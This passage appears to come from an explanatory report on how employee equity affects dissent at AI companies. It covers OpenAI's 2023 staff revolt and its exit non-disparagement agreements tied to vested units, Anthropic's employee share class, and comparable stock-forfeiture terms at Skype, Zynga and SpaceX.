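Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, gave a similar account on the podcast The TED AI Show in May 2024. She said staff had come to believe that the company would be destroyed unless he returned at once. Some, she said, hoped to make money in the tender offer, while others loved their team or feared for their jobs. She added that people were afraid to oppose Altman because they had seen him retaliate against others. Toner had an obvious interest in explaining the revolt without faulting the board's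 judgement, but several of the motives she listed reflect well on the signers.

The board had also given people good reason to distrust it. It never explained in any detail what Altman had done, so employees had to weigh an unspecified accusation against a leader they knew. In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever said he had not expected staff to feel strongly either way about the dismissal. He also recalled executives warning the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and Toner replying, in effect, that this could be consistent with its mission. The staff letter complained about the same remark, which might have led even employees who owned no shares to sign.

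Nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed. The company had roughly doubled its staff during 2023, so hundreds of the signers had been there for less than a year and can have had little or nothing to sell in the tender offer. An immediate payout cannot have been their motive, though money may still have mattered to them because their unvested units could lose value. Probably the sale made long-serving employees keen to organise, and loyalty, distrust of the board and the growing list of names brought in the rest.

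### Anthropic's shares for employees

While OpenAI was in turmoil, investors and customers kept asking Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told them it could not, Time reports. Anthropic's seven co-founders, who had all worked at OpenAI, gave the power to choose directors to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, it added a class of shares that gives its staff a formal vote.

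Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October, sets out five classes of common stock.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Right to profits or sale value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, co-founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on "certain limited matters" | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on matters put to stockholders generally | No |
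| N | Mainly strategic partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |

Employees who own Class A shares can vote like anyone else, but to little effect. All Class A shares together can never carry more than 49.9 percent of the vote, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The co-founders own about 240 million Class A shares each, or roughly a tenth of the company between them, judging by Lichtenberg's figure for another holding. If they each give away 80 percent of their equity, as they have pledged, they would own about 2 percent of the company between them and still hold 50.1 percent of the vote.

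The founders' share was added late. The first confidential draft of the filing gave control to the trust alone, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a lawyer's comparison of seven drafts.

Unlike with ordinary stock, employees' Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. An early employee who pledges half of a $100 million holding would get about 100 times as many votes as a recent hire who pledges half of a $1 million holding. Class E gives staff as a group more say, but most of it goes to people who joined early and can afford to pledge many shares.

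A pledge also changes what a voter stands to lose. If an employee has $10 million of shares and pledges $8 million of them, a 3 percent fall in the price costs her $60,000 and her charities $240,000. Without the pledge, she would have lost the full $300,000. The pledge makes her much freer to support something that lowers the price if she mainly worries about her own wealth, but no freer if she cares just as much about what the charities would do with the money. A lower price doesn't reduce her votes in either case, because they depend on the number of shares.

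Staff seem to vote on matters of who controls the company, not how it runs its business. Mowshowitz says that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. If the founders need employees' votes to do that, employees could protect the trust by refusing. If they instead sided with the founders, as OpenAI's staff sided with Altman, they could help remove a check on the founders. Their choice would depend on whom they believe in a dispute.

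Press reports before the filing had described the employee stock as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), but this does not mean that staff settle arguments among the founders. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* explains that a majority of the seven founders normally decides how to vote the founders' share. If they can't reach a majority, Lichtenberg reports, the share follows the split among Class A voters.

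Employees also lose their special vote when the founders lose theirs, because Class E expires with Class F. That process starts after 90 consecutive days with fewer than three of the seven founders eligible. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus, adds that another 450 days must pass before the company takes back the founders' share for no payment. The trust could then still choose most of the board. Ordinary shareholders, including staff, would elect the rest without the founders outvoting them. But changing the board would be slow because, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors would serve staggered three-year terms.

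A Class E vote therefore gives employees only a narrow say, with no obvious way to object to a product release, a customer or a cancelled safety test. OpenAI's staff had no votes in 2023 and still got the board replaced, because they could all leave at once. Anthropic's staff can also threaten to leave together, and in most disputes that probably still gives them more influence than their votes do.

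### Which objections do shares favour?

The surveys and the OpenAI letter both suggest that equity favours objections that protect a company's value over those that threaten it. Employees who own shares seem slightly more willing to confront colleagues who cost them money, and OpenAI's staff protested when the board's decision endangered a share sale. The research on stock options and fraud offers weaker support for this, since companies with larger option grants had fewer whistleblowers.

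A fair test would compare how the same employees respond to both kinds of dispute, and events at OpenAI allow a rough comparison. In May 2024, two leaders of its safety work resigned, and one of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His complaint was more likely to hurt the company's value than to protect it, and far fewer colleagues supported it publicly than had signed the letter supporting Altman.

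But the two disputes differed in too many ways to attribute the contrast to equity. Fewer employees may have agreed with Leike than with the letter. The letter's signers had the support of most of the company's executives and its largest investor, whereas anyone who backed Leike would have been opposing the people who set their pay. Criticism that suits powerful people is safer whether or not the critics own shares. To test the effect of equity, a researcher would need to find employees with the same views and bosses but different amounts of equity, and compare how many spoke up.

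It can also be unclear which kind of objection an employee is making. In another invented example, a safety test would delay a product and certainly lower the company's value by 2 percent. Skipping the test would create a 10 percent chance of an accident that lowers the value by 40 percent, an average loss of 4 percent. An employee with $1 million of shares who expects to keep them for years gains about $20,000 on average if she gets the test restored. A colleague with the same holding who can sell it all next month, before any accident is likely, loses $20,000 if she gets the test restored. Equity would encourage the first employee to object and discourage the second, even if their objections were the same.

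The OpenAI letter was ambiguous in this way too. The signers tried to preserve the company by threatening to leave together, which would have destroyed most of what they owned. Their shares did not stop them from making the threat, presumably because they expected the board to give in.

Shares give employees no financial reason to object when the harm falls on people outside the company and the company never has to pay for it. In the example, the accident lowers the share price because customers leave or courts award damages. If the victims could neither trace the harm nor sue, the price might hardly move, and even the patient shareholder would lose money by insisting on the test. Besides compensating victims, laws that make companies liable for the damage they cause therefore bring the interests of employees who own shares closer to those of the public. An objection on the public's behalf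 can then protect the employees' own wealth too.

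## What happened with OpenAI's exit agreements?

Employees who resign lose their unvested equity whether or not they later criticise the company, so the threat of losing it can't keep them quiet after they leave. OpenAI instead used equity that departing employees had already earned. Until May 2024, it told them they could keep their vested profit units only if they signed a release that included a lifelong promise not to criticise the company.

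The arrangement came to light after outsiders began to wonder why former employees would not talk. When the safety leaders Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned in May 2024, Leike's first announcement was "I resigned", and former colleagues did not explain what was going on. In the online forum thread *Can you confirm or deny whether you signed any NDA*, someone put that question to a former employee. A commenter took former employees' repeated failure to answer as a sign that they had signed an agreement they could not mention.

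The guess was right. On 17 May, Kelsey Piper, a journalist at the news site Vox, reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024) that she had seen the agreement. Five days later, a second report for Vox drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents and reproduced the most important ones.

### What leavers had to sign

OpenAI's staff held their units through a holding company called Aestas. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) gave anyone who left 60 days to sign a general release of legal claims against the company. The units of anyone who did not sign would be "cancelled and reduced to zero" from the day they left.

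That clause concerns legal claims and does not mention criticism, so an employee who read it when she joined would have expected to give up only her right to sue. But the clause also let OpenAI decide which releases were acceptable, and OpenAI put the promise of silence in the release. The table sets out the main terms of a release that OpenAI (2024) prepared for someone who had resigned.

| Subject | What the leaver agreed to |
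|---|---|
| Payment | She keeps her vested units and receives nothing else |
| Legal claims | She gives up claims against OpenAI, including for retaliation and whistleblowing, except where the law forbids it |
| Criticism | She makes no disparaging or derogatory statement to anyone, in a way calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation, about the company, its officers, its staff or its investors |
| Secrecy | She keeps the terms confidential "now and forever", except from her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family |
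| Breach | OpenAI can claim damages and take back her units |
| Disputes | A private arbitrator in San Francisco decides, and the loser generally pays the winner's legal fees |
| Deadline | The offer lapses after seven days |

The promise not to criticise OpenAI had no end date and no exception for true statements. The agreement did allow departing employees to give information to government agencies, but that permission appears in a paragraph about lawsuits, well away from the ban on criticism, and someone reading in a hurry could easily have missed it.

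Companies often pay departing employees to sign a release, for instance a few months' salary. OpenAI offered its departing employees only the units they had already earned. Contracts normally require each side to give something, so an employee could have argued that OpenAI had given her nothing in exchange for her silence. OpenAI could have replied that she had never owned the units outright, because they had always come with the 60-day condition. Someone would have had to risk her units to find out which argument was stronger, and private arbitration might have kept the result secret.

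Secrecy made the promise more effective. Piper reported that former employees violated the agreement even by acknowledging that it existed. The release bans disclosure of its "terms", which is slightly narrower, but a former employee who explained why she could not answer a question would have revealed one of them. Journalists therefore could not tell whether a former employee who didn't criticize OpenAI was satisfied with the company or bound by the agreement.

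Departing employees had little time to get advice. The covering letter allowed 60 days to sign a release, but the release itself became void after seven days. When one employee asked for another week to review the documents, an OpenAI representative replied that the company needed a signature within seven days. When another asked for two more weeks, the company warned that not signing "could impact your equity" and said it was "doing things by the book". According to Vox, most people gave in. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer whom Piper consulted, called the threat to already vested equity "egregious and unusual".

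### Control over who could sell

One departing employee refused to sign the first agreement and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped telling him that it could cancel his units and instead told him he would not be able to sell them. It warned in its new documents that anyone who did not sign would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events".

At a private company, the threat of being excluded from tender offers is almost as strong as the threat of having units cancelled. Holders of Aestas units could not transfer them without OpenAI's consent, and OpenAI had no stock market listing in prospect. A former employee excluded from every tender offer would still own units worth perhaps millions of dollars on paper, but could turn them into cash only if OpenAI relented, bought them itself or eventually went public. They might still have received a share of any profits, though the Aestas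 agreement warned that the company might never make a profit.

The power to shut her out came from the Aestas agreement, as did several others:

- OpenAI decided who could take part in each tender offer, how much they could sell, when and at what price.
- It could buy out a former employee at any time, at what the agreement called fair market value, whether or not she wanted to sell.
- It could remove a holder whose continued membership it judged, in good faith, to be "materially adverse" to its interests, and then reduce her units to zero.

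The power to remove a holder was potentially the most dangerous for a critic, because a company might well regard public criticism as adverse to its interests. The agreement does not make clear whether OpenAI could have used this power against someone who had already left. Either way, the power gave people a reason to worry even after they had signed.

Former employees also worried that OpenAI could use its power to buy people out to take their units for nothing. In CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024), several of them said that with every grant they had to send the US tax authority a form stating that the grant's fair market value was $0. They had asked OpenAI whether it could use that figure to buy them out. The form gave the value on the day of the grant, when a right to share only in future growth can plausibly count as worth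 nothing, so it was weak support for paying $0 years later. OpenAI said it had never required a repurchase at that price.

Some of these powers were ordinary. Doug Brayley, a lawyer at Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that private companies generally keep a lot of discretion over buying back their equity and that OpenAI was far from alone in playing "hardball". But Benton-Hayes and Piper found the threat to take away vested equity unusual, and OpenAI had combined it with a demand for silence.

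### Why the threat worked without being used

OpenAI has consistently said that it never cancelled anyone's vested units. Even if that is true, the threat could have silenced many people, because departing employees have to decide based on what they expect to happen.

Suppose a departing employee has $2 million of vested units and doesn't particularly want to criticise OpenAI. If she thinks refusing to sign carries only a 1 percent chance of losing the units, refusing has an expected cost of $20,000 and gains her almost nothing, so she signs. A year later she learns something that troubles her, but she has already promised to keep quiet, and OpenAI can try to take back the units if she breaks the promise. The agreement therefore bound people who had no complaint when they left, as well as those who did.

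The threat could work without OpenAI ever carrying it out. If 98 out of 100 departing employees sign, the company can simply let the other two keep their units. A record of no cancellations therefore doesn't show whether people took the threat seriously. OpenAI's later statement that it had not taken units away "even when people didn't sign" implies that a few people refused.

Leavers would have been much less afraid if they had known that earlier refusers had kept their units. They could not learn this from earlier leavers, because those who signed had promised not to discuss the terms and those who refused had good reason to stay quiet. Each new leaver had to judge the risk from the documents, usually within a week. The risk looked great because, under the Aestas agreement, units were cancelled automatically if the leaver did not sign.

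The threat also affected people who still worked at OpenAI. Gadgetblog's *OpenAI scraps controversial nondisparagement agreement with employees* describes how OpenAI reassured current staff when it withdrew the terms, because some feared they could lose their stock over careless remarks. Most employees eventually leave, and OpenAI would then control whether they could sell any remaining stock.

Employees who had already sold their units were best protected. OpenAI's third tender offer ended in March 2024, and an employee who had sold most of her vested units in it could have refused to sign an exit agreement two months later at much less risk than a colleague who had sold none.

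### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 without signing the exit agreement. He had written that he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly when artificial general intelligence (AI that is generally smarter than humans) arrived. Piper reported that Kokotajlo had publicly confirmed he had to give up what would probably have been a huge sum to avoid signing.

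Kokotajlo wrote in a comment on the forum LessWrong that the equity was hard to value but would probably have made up at least 85 percent of his family's net worth. He later told The New York Times that it was worth roughly $1.7 million. These figures suggest that the family had about $300,000 in other assets. Gadgetblog reports that a former employee gave up equity worth several times their family's net worth. This may well be Kokotajlo, since his equity was probably worth more than five times his family's other assets.

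If Kokotajlo thought he had an even chance of losing the units, his expected loss was $850,000. That figure understates the sacrifice because he had so little other wealth. If each doubling of his wealth was worth the same to him, he would have paid about $1.2 million to avoid the risk. But he seems to have thought the loss was close to certain.

After refusing to sign, he still owed OpenAI the confidentiality he had promised when he joined, so he could not publish technical secrets or internal documents. But he could say that he had lost confidence in the company and confirm that he had given up equity by not signing, and signers could not safely do either.

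Kokotajlo's case does not show whether OpenAI would have carried out its threat. He left in April, so his 60 days had not run out when Piper's first report appeared on 17 May, and by then cancelling his units would have been a public relations disaster. OpenAI soon promised that people who had not signed would also keep their units. If OpenAI kept that promise, Kokotajlo lost nothing, but when he decided not to sign, he expected to lose most of what his family owned.

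### What did OpenAI's leaders know?

OpenAI first responded after Piper's report appeared. A spokesperson said that the company had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. People close to the company told Piper that, as they understood it, this was a change of policy. When asked whether it was, the spokesperson said only that the statement "reflects reality".

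Sam Altman apologised on 18 May. He wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should never have been in its documents. He also wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in an internal message that the provision dated from 2019, that his team had noticed it about a month earlier, and that he was to blame for the delay.

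The documents in the second Vox report complicated these apologies. Kwon had signed the exit letter that made vested units conditional on a release. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the release, which banned criticism. Altman's signature appeared three times on the last page of the Aestas agreement, dated 10 April 2023, which contained the cancellation clause and OpenAI's powers over share sales. Piper asked OpenAI how the clauses had got into the documents without Altman's knowledge. Kwon apologised but did not answer directly.

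Altman's signature proves that he approved the agreement, but not that he read all of it. The cancellation clause is on page 51 of a dense legal document, and chief executives sign many such documents on their lawyers' advice. He may also have known about the clause but not how staff were using it on departing employees. Kwon's position is harder to explain, because he signed the exit letter as OpenAI's top lawyer, and the letter is short and states the condition plainly.

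At least one former colleague did not believe Altman. In April 2025, twelve former employees asked a federal court in California for permission to support Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI over its move away from non-profit control. Fortune (2025) reported that one of them, Todor Markov, told the court that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew about the exit practices and how involved he was in them. Markov's statement is his own judgement, not a court's finding, and he had joined Anthropic, a competitor.

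The trial did not resolve the matter, because the jury decided in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late and never ruled on his underlying claims, according to National Law Review. Those claims were about OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company, so a verdict on them might not have addressed the exit agreements either. *The OpenAI Files*, which two non-profit watchdogs published in June 2025, collects legal documents, press coverage and insiders' accounts of the company's leadership (Nolan, 2025). It makes the record easier to consult, but the watchdogs, like journalists, cannot compel anyone to answer questions under oath.

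### Releasing former staff

On 23 May 2024, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It also promised not to enforce its bans on criticising the company and recruiting its staff, according to CNBC. OpenAI said it would remove non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers, and a spokesperson said the company was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now".

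The release excluded people whose non-disparagement promise was mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also agreed not to criticise them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release applied to "a majority" of past employees. Departing employees usually need some bargaining power to obtain a mutual promise, so those still bound may have included senior people who knew a lot about how the company made its decisions.

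The memo also did not promise equal access to share sales. Piper had urged OpenAI to commit to never excluding anyone from a sale for refusing to sign or for criticising the company. In late May, a former employee emailed OpenAI to ask whether it would exclude people from tender offers under any circumstances, and whether it would force former staff to sell. He wrote in the email, which he later shared with CNBC, that he and others needed answers before they could feel "safe from retaliation". He had not received any by the time CNBC published its article on 11 June.

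Trust was also slow to return inside the company. An employee who resigned in early June wrote in one of OpenAI's main internal chat channels that the leaders' responses had completely broken his trust in them. He asked Altman by name how anyone could trust him to develop powerful AI responsibly when he had failed at something as basic as not threatening departing staff. Exposure of the threat had led a departing employee to make some of the criticism that the threat was meant to prevent.

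### New rules for share sales

OpenAI's earlier tender offers had treated people who left worse than those who stayed. In at least two offers, a former employee could sell no more than $2 million of units, while a current employee could sell $10 million. Former employees also usually sold months later. Those who had joined competitors could not take part in the offers and had to sell separately to OpenAI or to investors it had approved.

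OpenAI gave practical reasons for these differences in an internal document that CNBC obtained. It said that dealing with current staff first avoided delays. It also said that the law required it to give all sellers in an offer the same information, so including competitors' employees would have meant showing them financial data and details of its negotiations with Microsoft. The concern about competitors is reasonable, but neither reason explains why a former employee who had retired or joined a university could sell only a fifth as much as current staff.

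The lower limit was costly even for former employees who never criticised the company. Someone with $10 million of vested units could sell everything in one offer if she stayed. If she left, she needed five offers, and OpenAI planned to hold about one a year. Meanwhile, her remaining units could fall in value, and she depended on the company to keep inviting her to sell. Larry Albukerk, whose firm helps technology workers sell private shares, told CNBC that such treatment signals to employees that "the second you leave, you're not on our team".

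OpenAI abandoned most of these rules later in June. CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) describes a document in which OpenAI promised current and former staff the same sales limit and let former staff working for competitors take part in the official offers on the same terms as other former staff. OpenAI also promised not to enforce the clause that let it buy people out against their will, and to revise its agreements to match.

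Current staff kept the advantage of selling first if holders want to sell more units than investors want to buy. Suppose current staff offer $900 million of units, former staff offer $600 million and investors will buy $1 billion. Current staff would sell everything, and former staff would sell $100 million, a sixth of what they offered. OpenAI did not say whether former staff could join its donation rounds, in which employees had given vested equity to charity and received tax benefits.

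Fortune (2024) reported in December that OpenAI had loosened its rules for the next share sale, which was then under way. It added that Anthropic's leaders Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, all formerly of OpenAI, might be able to sell any OpenAI shares they still owned. If OpenAI was willing to let the heads of a rival company sell, an ordinary critic had less reason to fear exclusion. However, OpenAI had chosen this policy and might change it, so former employees' confidence in it depended on how much they trusted the company.

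### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In June 2024, one or more whistleblowers filed a complaint with the SEC about OpenAI's agreements, and on 1 July they sent a seven-page letter to the agency's chairman. The SEC has a rule against impeding people who want to report possible violations to it. The office of Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator, passed the letter to the press, and The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024) made it public.

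The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had required staff to waive government whistleblower rewards and to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also said its non-disparagement terms contained no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC. Their lawyer called the agreements "clear violations" of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law behind the SEC's whistleblower programme (Kohn, 2024, *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn*). OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

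The release that Vox published supports these allegations only in part. It allowed departing employees to give information to any state or federal agency, which would include the SEC. But it also required them to get the chief operating officer's written consent before disclosing confidential information, a category broad enough to cover OpenAI's "practices" and "philosophies". They would have had to work out that the permission overrode the need for consent. The release also made them give up money they might win through an agency's case, though it is debatable whether this covered a reward the government pays from its own funds.

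The complaint also concerned employment and confidentiality agreements, whose wording may have been more restrictive than this release. Kohn told The Post that employees had faced threats of "severe sanctions" for revealing company information, with no mention of their right to report it to the government.

Kohn said the SEC had responded to the complaint, but The Post could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation. On 1 August, Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman to ask how many SEC investigations OpenAI had faced since 2023, and how many employees had asked the company's permission to give information to federal authorities. If OpenAI had received no such requests, employees might have been afraid to ask, known that they did not need permission, or had nothing to report.

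OpenAI was meanwhile trying to satisfy other members of Congress, and Kwon pledged in a letter to five senators that the company would not enforce non-disparagement agreements (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). Altman wrote the next day that in May OpenAI had "voided" those terms and its right to cancel vested equity, a right he said it had never used (Press Herald, 2024). He did not mention the exception for mutual promises.

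Nobody has publicly identified anyone whose units OpenAI cancelled, but politicians sometimes described the threat as if the company had carried it out. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan (2024) wrote to Altman that departing employees would lose all their vested equity if they criticised the company, a threat the documents did contain.

### How many critics did the agreements silence?

The documents and emails leave little doubt that OpenAI used vested equity to obtain promises of silence. They do not show how much criticism this prevented, because people who decide not to speak usually leave no record of what they would have said. Counting signatures would not help much, since some signers had no complaint and others would have kept quiet anyway out of loyalty, fear for their careers or respect for their duty of confidentiality as employees.

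The long secrecy of the terms is better evidence. By Kwon's account, the equity provision had existed since 2019, but the public learned of it only in 2024. Former employees had an obvious reason to warn their old colleagues about it, whatever they thought of OpenAI's products, so contentment is an unlikely explanation for their silence. This suggests that the ban on discussing the terms worked well for several years. Their silence is weaker evidence about other subjects, on which many may have had nothing critical to say.

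Despite the agreements, former employees gave Piper hundreds of pages of documents, mostly without revealing their names. So the threat seems to have led some critics to stay anonymous rather than keep quiet. Anonymous sources can expose a document, which readers can judge for themselves, more easily than they can make a case about safety, where readers want to know who is speaking and how much they saw.

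Comparing criticism before and after May 2024 cannot reliably show whether the threat had kept people quiet. Within two weeks of the memo, current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter asking AI companies to protect people who raise concerns. But Sutskever and Leike had just resigned, the safety team they led had broken up, and the scandal itself had given people something new to criticise. Any of these could have increased criticism even if the threat had never deterred anyone.

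A better test would compare former employees whom the memo released with similar ones who had made mutual promises and remained bound. Both groups read the same news, so if the threat had mattered, public criticism should have increased more among those released. A researcher would need to know who had signed which agreement, and the groups would be small. Those with mutual promises were also probably more senior, which could itself affect how much they spoke.

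Withdrawing the terms mainly helped people who had already left. Employees who objected while still at OpenAI could lose their jobs, and would then normally lose their unvested equity too. In October 2026 the company defended dismissing several safety researchers over an alleged breach of trust. The researchers said their dismissal would make others who work on safety afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

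## What other terms let a company take back or block shares?

OpenAI made former employees' silence a condition of keeping equity they had already earned. Other companies have used different terms that put employees' shares at risk, usually for reasons that had little to do with criticism. Such terms can still deter dissent, especially if the company alone decides when they apply. The table compares four documented cases.

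| Case | Who decided | Trigger | Vested shares at risk? | Apparent purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skype, 2011 | The board | Resignation, or dismissal for cause | Yes | Keeping staff |
| Zynga, 2011 | The chief executive and other executives | A judgement that someone had too much stock | No | Recovering stock for other uses |
| SpaceX, reported in 2024 | The company | Dismissal for cause, dishonesty or a breach of policy | Yes | Punishing misconduct and controlling who owned shares |
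| Anthropic, until 2024 | The company set the terms and the leaver chose whether to accept | Taking severance pay | No | Preventing criticism |

### Skype's right to buy back vested shares

Yee Lee lost his vested options by choosing to leave Skype, the internet calling company, according to *Defending Skype and private equity* (Primack, 2011). His *Stock Option Grant Agreement* (2011) covered 750 shares at an exercise price of $255.52 each. When he left, Skype could make him exercise his vested options and then buy the shares back at the price he had paid.

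If 200 of his options had vested and each share was worth $400, he would have paid $51,104 for shares worth $80,000. Skype would have bought them back for the same price, leaving him with no gain.

Few employees would have understood this from the agreement. It mentions repurchase in the last sentence of a long paragraph about the partnership that held the shares, and leaves the conditions to a separate document. *Two Contract-Language Lessons from the Skype Mess*, a post by a specialist in contract drafting, quotes a Reuters blogger who found the sentence "borderline unreadable".

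Skype's spokesman defended the clause as a way to keep good people, saying "You've got to be in it to win it," in a press statement that a commenter quoted in TWAndrews (2011), *Skype options turn out to be worthless*. Skype had exempted Lee from its plan's non-competition terms, so it was evidently not trying to punish him for joining a rival, and nothing suggests that he had criticised the company. But under the same clause, an employee who resigned in protest would have lost the gain on all her vested options as well as her unvested ones.

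Primack (2011), in *Skype's stock situation*, attributes the dispute to how much private equity firms, which controlled Skype, differ from the venture capital investors who fund most startups. Lee had signed the agreement and did not bring a legal claim. Another employee left on much better terms, under a *Separation Agreement and Release* in which Skype sped up the vesting of almost 19,000 options and allowed three years to exercise vested ones.

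Repurchase rights may not even help a company keep its staff. *You Got To Be In It To Win It*, a post on a venture investor's blog, argues that employees who discovered them tended to leave because they no longer believed their equity would pay off. This is one investor's experience, but it is plausible, since an employee with no real hope of a gain gives up little by resigning.

### Zynga's demand for unvested shares

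Zynga, the maker of FarmVille, needed no special clause to take shares back. As it prepared for a public listing that could have valued it at close to $20 billion, its chief executive, Mark Pincus, and several other executives decided that they had given some early employees too much stock. They told certain employees to give back some of it or lose their jobs, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Fox News.

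Zynga's demand covered only unvested options, as Fortune (2011) pointed out, and a dismissed employee would have lost all of those anyway. Suppose an employee had $1 million of unvested options and her manager asked for $400,000 of them. She would lose the full $1 million if she was dismissed for refusing, but could still earn the other $600,000 if she agreed. Agreeing therefore made financial sense, even if she thought the demand was unfair.

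Fortune reported that Pincus preferred to move underperforming employees to lesser roles and reduce their options to match, rather than dismiss them. NASPP (2011), an association for people who run stock plans, added that Zynga was short of shares for new grants and wanted to limit the dilution of existing shareholders. It reported that no court had tested the practice, but the consensus was that it was apparently legal. Cifaldi (2011) reported that two employees had hired lawyers to negotiate a settlement.

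None of these accounts suggests that Zynga singled out critics. But any company that can dismiss staff at will could make the same demand of a critic and give poor performance as the reason. An employee who knows her managers are reviewing who has too much stock also has good reason not to annoy them.

### SpaceX's penalties for misconduct

Before it went public in June 2026, SpaceX could buy back a former employee's vested shares within six months of her departure, whatever her reason for leaving. This right appears in SpaceX's *Amended & Restated 2015 Equity Incentive Plan*, which the company filed for its listing along with a standard option agreement. SpaceX normally had to pay fair market value, which its board determined, but the option agreement set the price at $0 if the company had dismissed her for cause.

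The plan's definition of cause includes serious crimes, fraud, gross misconduct, an intentional and material breach of any agreement with the company, and unauthorised disclosure of confidential information. SpaceX decided "in its sole discretion" whether a dismissal was for cause. An engineer who gave a journalist test results about a dangerous rocket part could therefore have lost her job and all the shares she had acquired under the plan. Any vested options she had not exercised would have lapsed immediately.

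She could even have ended up worse off than if she had never received the shares. If she had paid $80,000 in income tax on shares worth $200,000, a repurchase at $0 would have left her $80,000 poorer, unless she could recover some of the tax.

She would have had a good argument against the $0 price, because the plan sets the repurchase price of vested shares at fair market value and overrides the option agreement wherever the two conflict. But the plan also makes the board's good-faith interpretations final, so she might have needed an expensive legal fight to win. The option agreement under SpaceX's *2024 Equity Incentive Plan* kept the $0 price.

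Repurchase at full market value could also be costly for a former employee, because she would miss any later growth. If SpaceX paid her $200,000 for shares that then tripled in value, she would miss a gain of $400,000.

TechCrunch reported in March 2024 that SpaceX could also bar current and former staff from its tender offers for reasons including "an act of dishonesty against the company" and breaking written policies. SpaceX generally held two of these sales a year, so anyone it barred might have had no way to sell shares until the company listed. SpaceX's later filings confirm the repurchase terms, while the evidence for the ban comes from TechCrunch's sources and the internal documents it saw.

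Mary Russell, a lawyer who specialises in stock options, told TechCrunch that it sounded unusual to exclude people from a tender offer for this kind of reason. She thought the same of a venture-backed startup having a right to buy back vested shares from people who had done nothing wrong. A former employee said the terms "keep everyone under their control, even if they have left the company". TechCrunch did not identify anyone who had lost shares for criticising SpaceX, but its sources described a chilling effect on staff.

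The repurchase right lasted only until SpaceX offered its shares to the public. The company completed its listing on 15 June 2026, according to *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). Once a lock-up ends, former employees can sell their shares on the stock market even if the company has banned them from tender offers.

### Severance pay in exchange for silence

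In 2024, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on the forum LessWrong that the company had put non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements by default, and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. He said Anthropic had since recognised that using the terms routinely conflicted with its mission, and had been removing them from its standard agreements since 1 June.

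An employee who refuses a severance agreement gives up only the severance. Suppose Anthropic had offered someone $60,000 to sign and she owned $2 million of vested shares. Refusing would have cost her $60,000. An OpenAI employee with the same amount in shares, who saw a 50 percent chance of losing them if she refused, would have faced an expected loss of $1 million. The $60,000 could still decide the matter for someone with few savings and no new job.

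Severance can include equity benefits, such as the faster vesting and extra time to exercise options in Skype's separation agreement. If a company offers these benefits in return for silence, it is partly paying with equity, although the employee keeps what she had already earned.

Some of Anthropic's agreements seem to have required signers to keep them secret. In a comment collected on the LessWrong page *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*, McCandlish wrote that the company was not claiming it had never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement, and that anyone who had signed one was now free to say so. A user called Habryka objected that this did not answer the question and pressed him to confirm that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign one.

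In March 2024 the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that enforces workers' right to organise, filed a complaint over similar terms in SpaceX's severance agreements. It alleged that the company had illegally made severance pay conditional on confidentiality and non-disparagement (Morris, 2024). Such a complaint opens a case and is not a ruling that the company broke the law.

### When courts enforce forfeiture

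In 2024 Delaware's Supreme Court made it easier for companies to take equity back from people who join a competitor. Its decisions affect many startups because many US companies incorporate in Delaware or choose Delaware law for their contracts.

A non-compete agreement bars a former employee from working for a rival. Courts usually consider whether its duration, geographic area and the kind of work it covers are reasonable before enforcing it. A forfeiture-for-competition term allows the former employee to work for a rival, but she gives up a benefit if she does.

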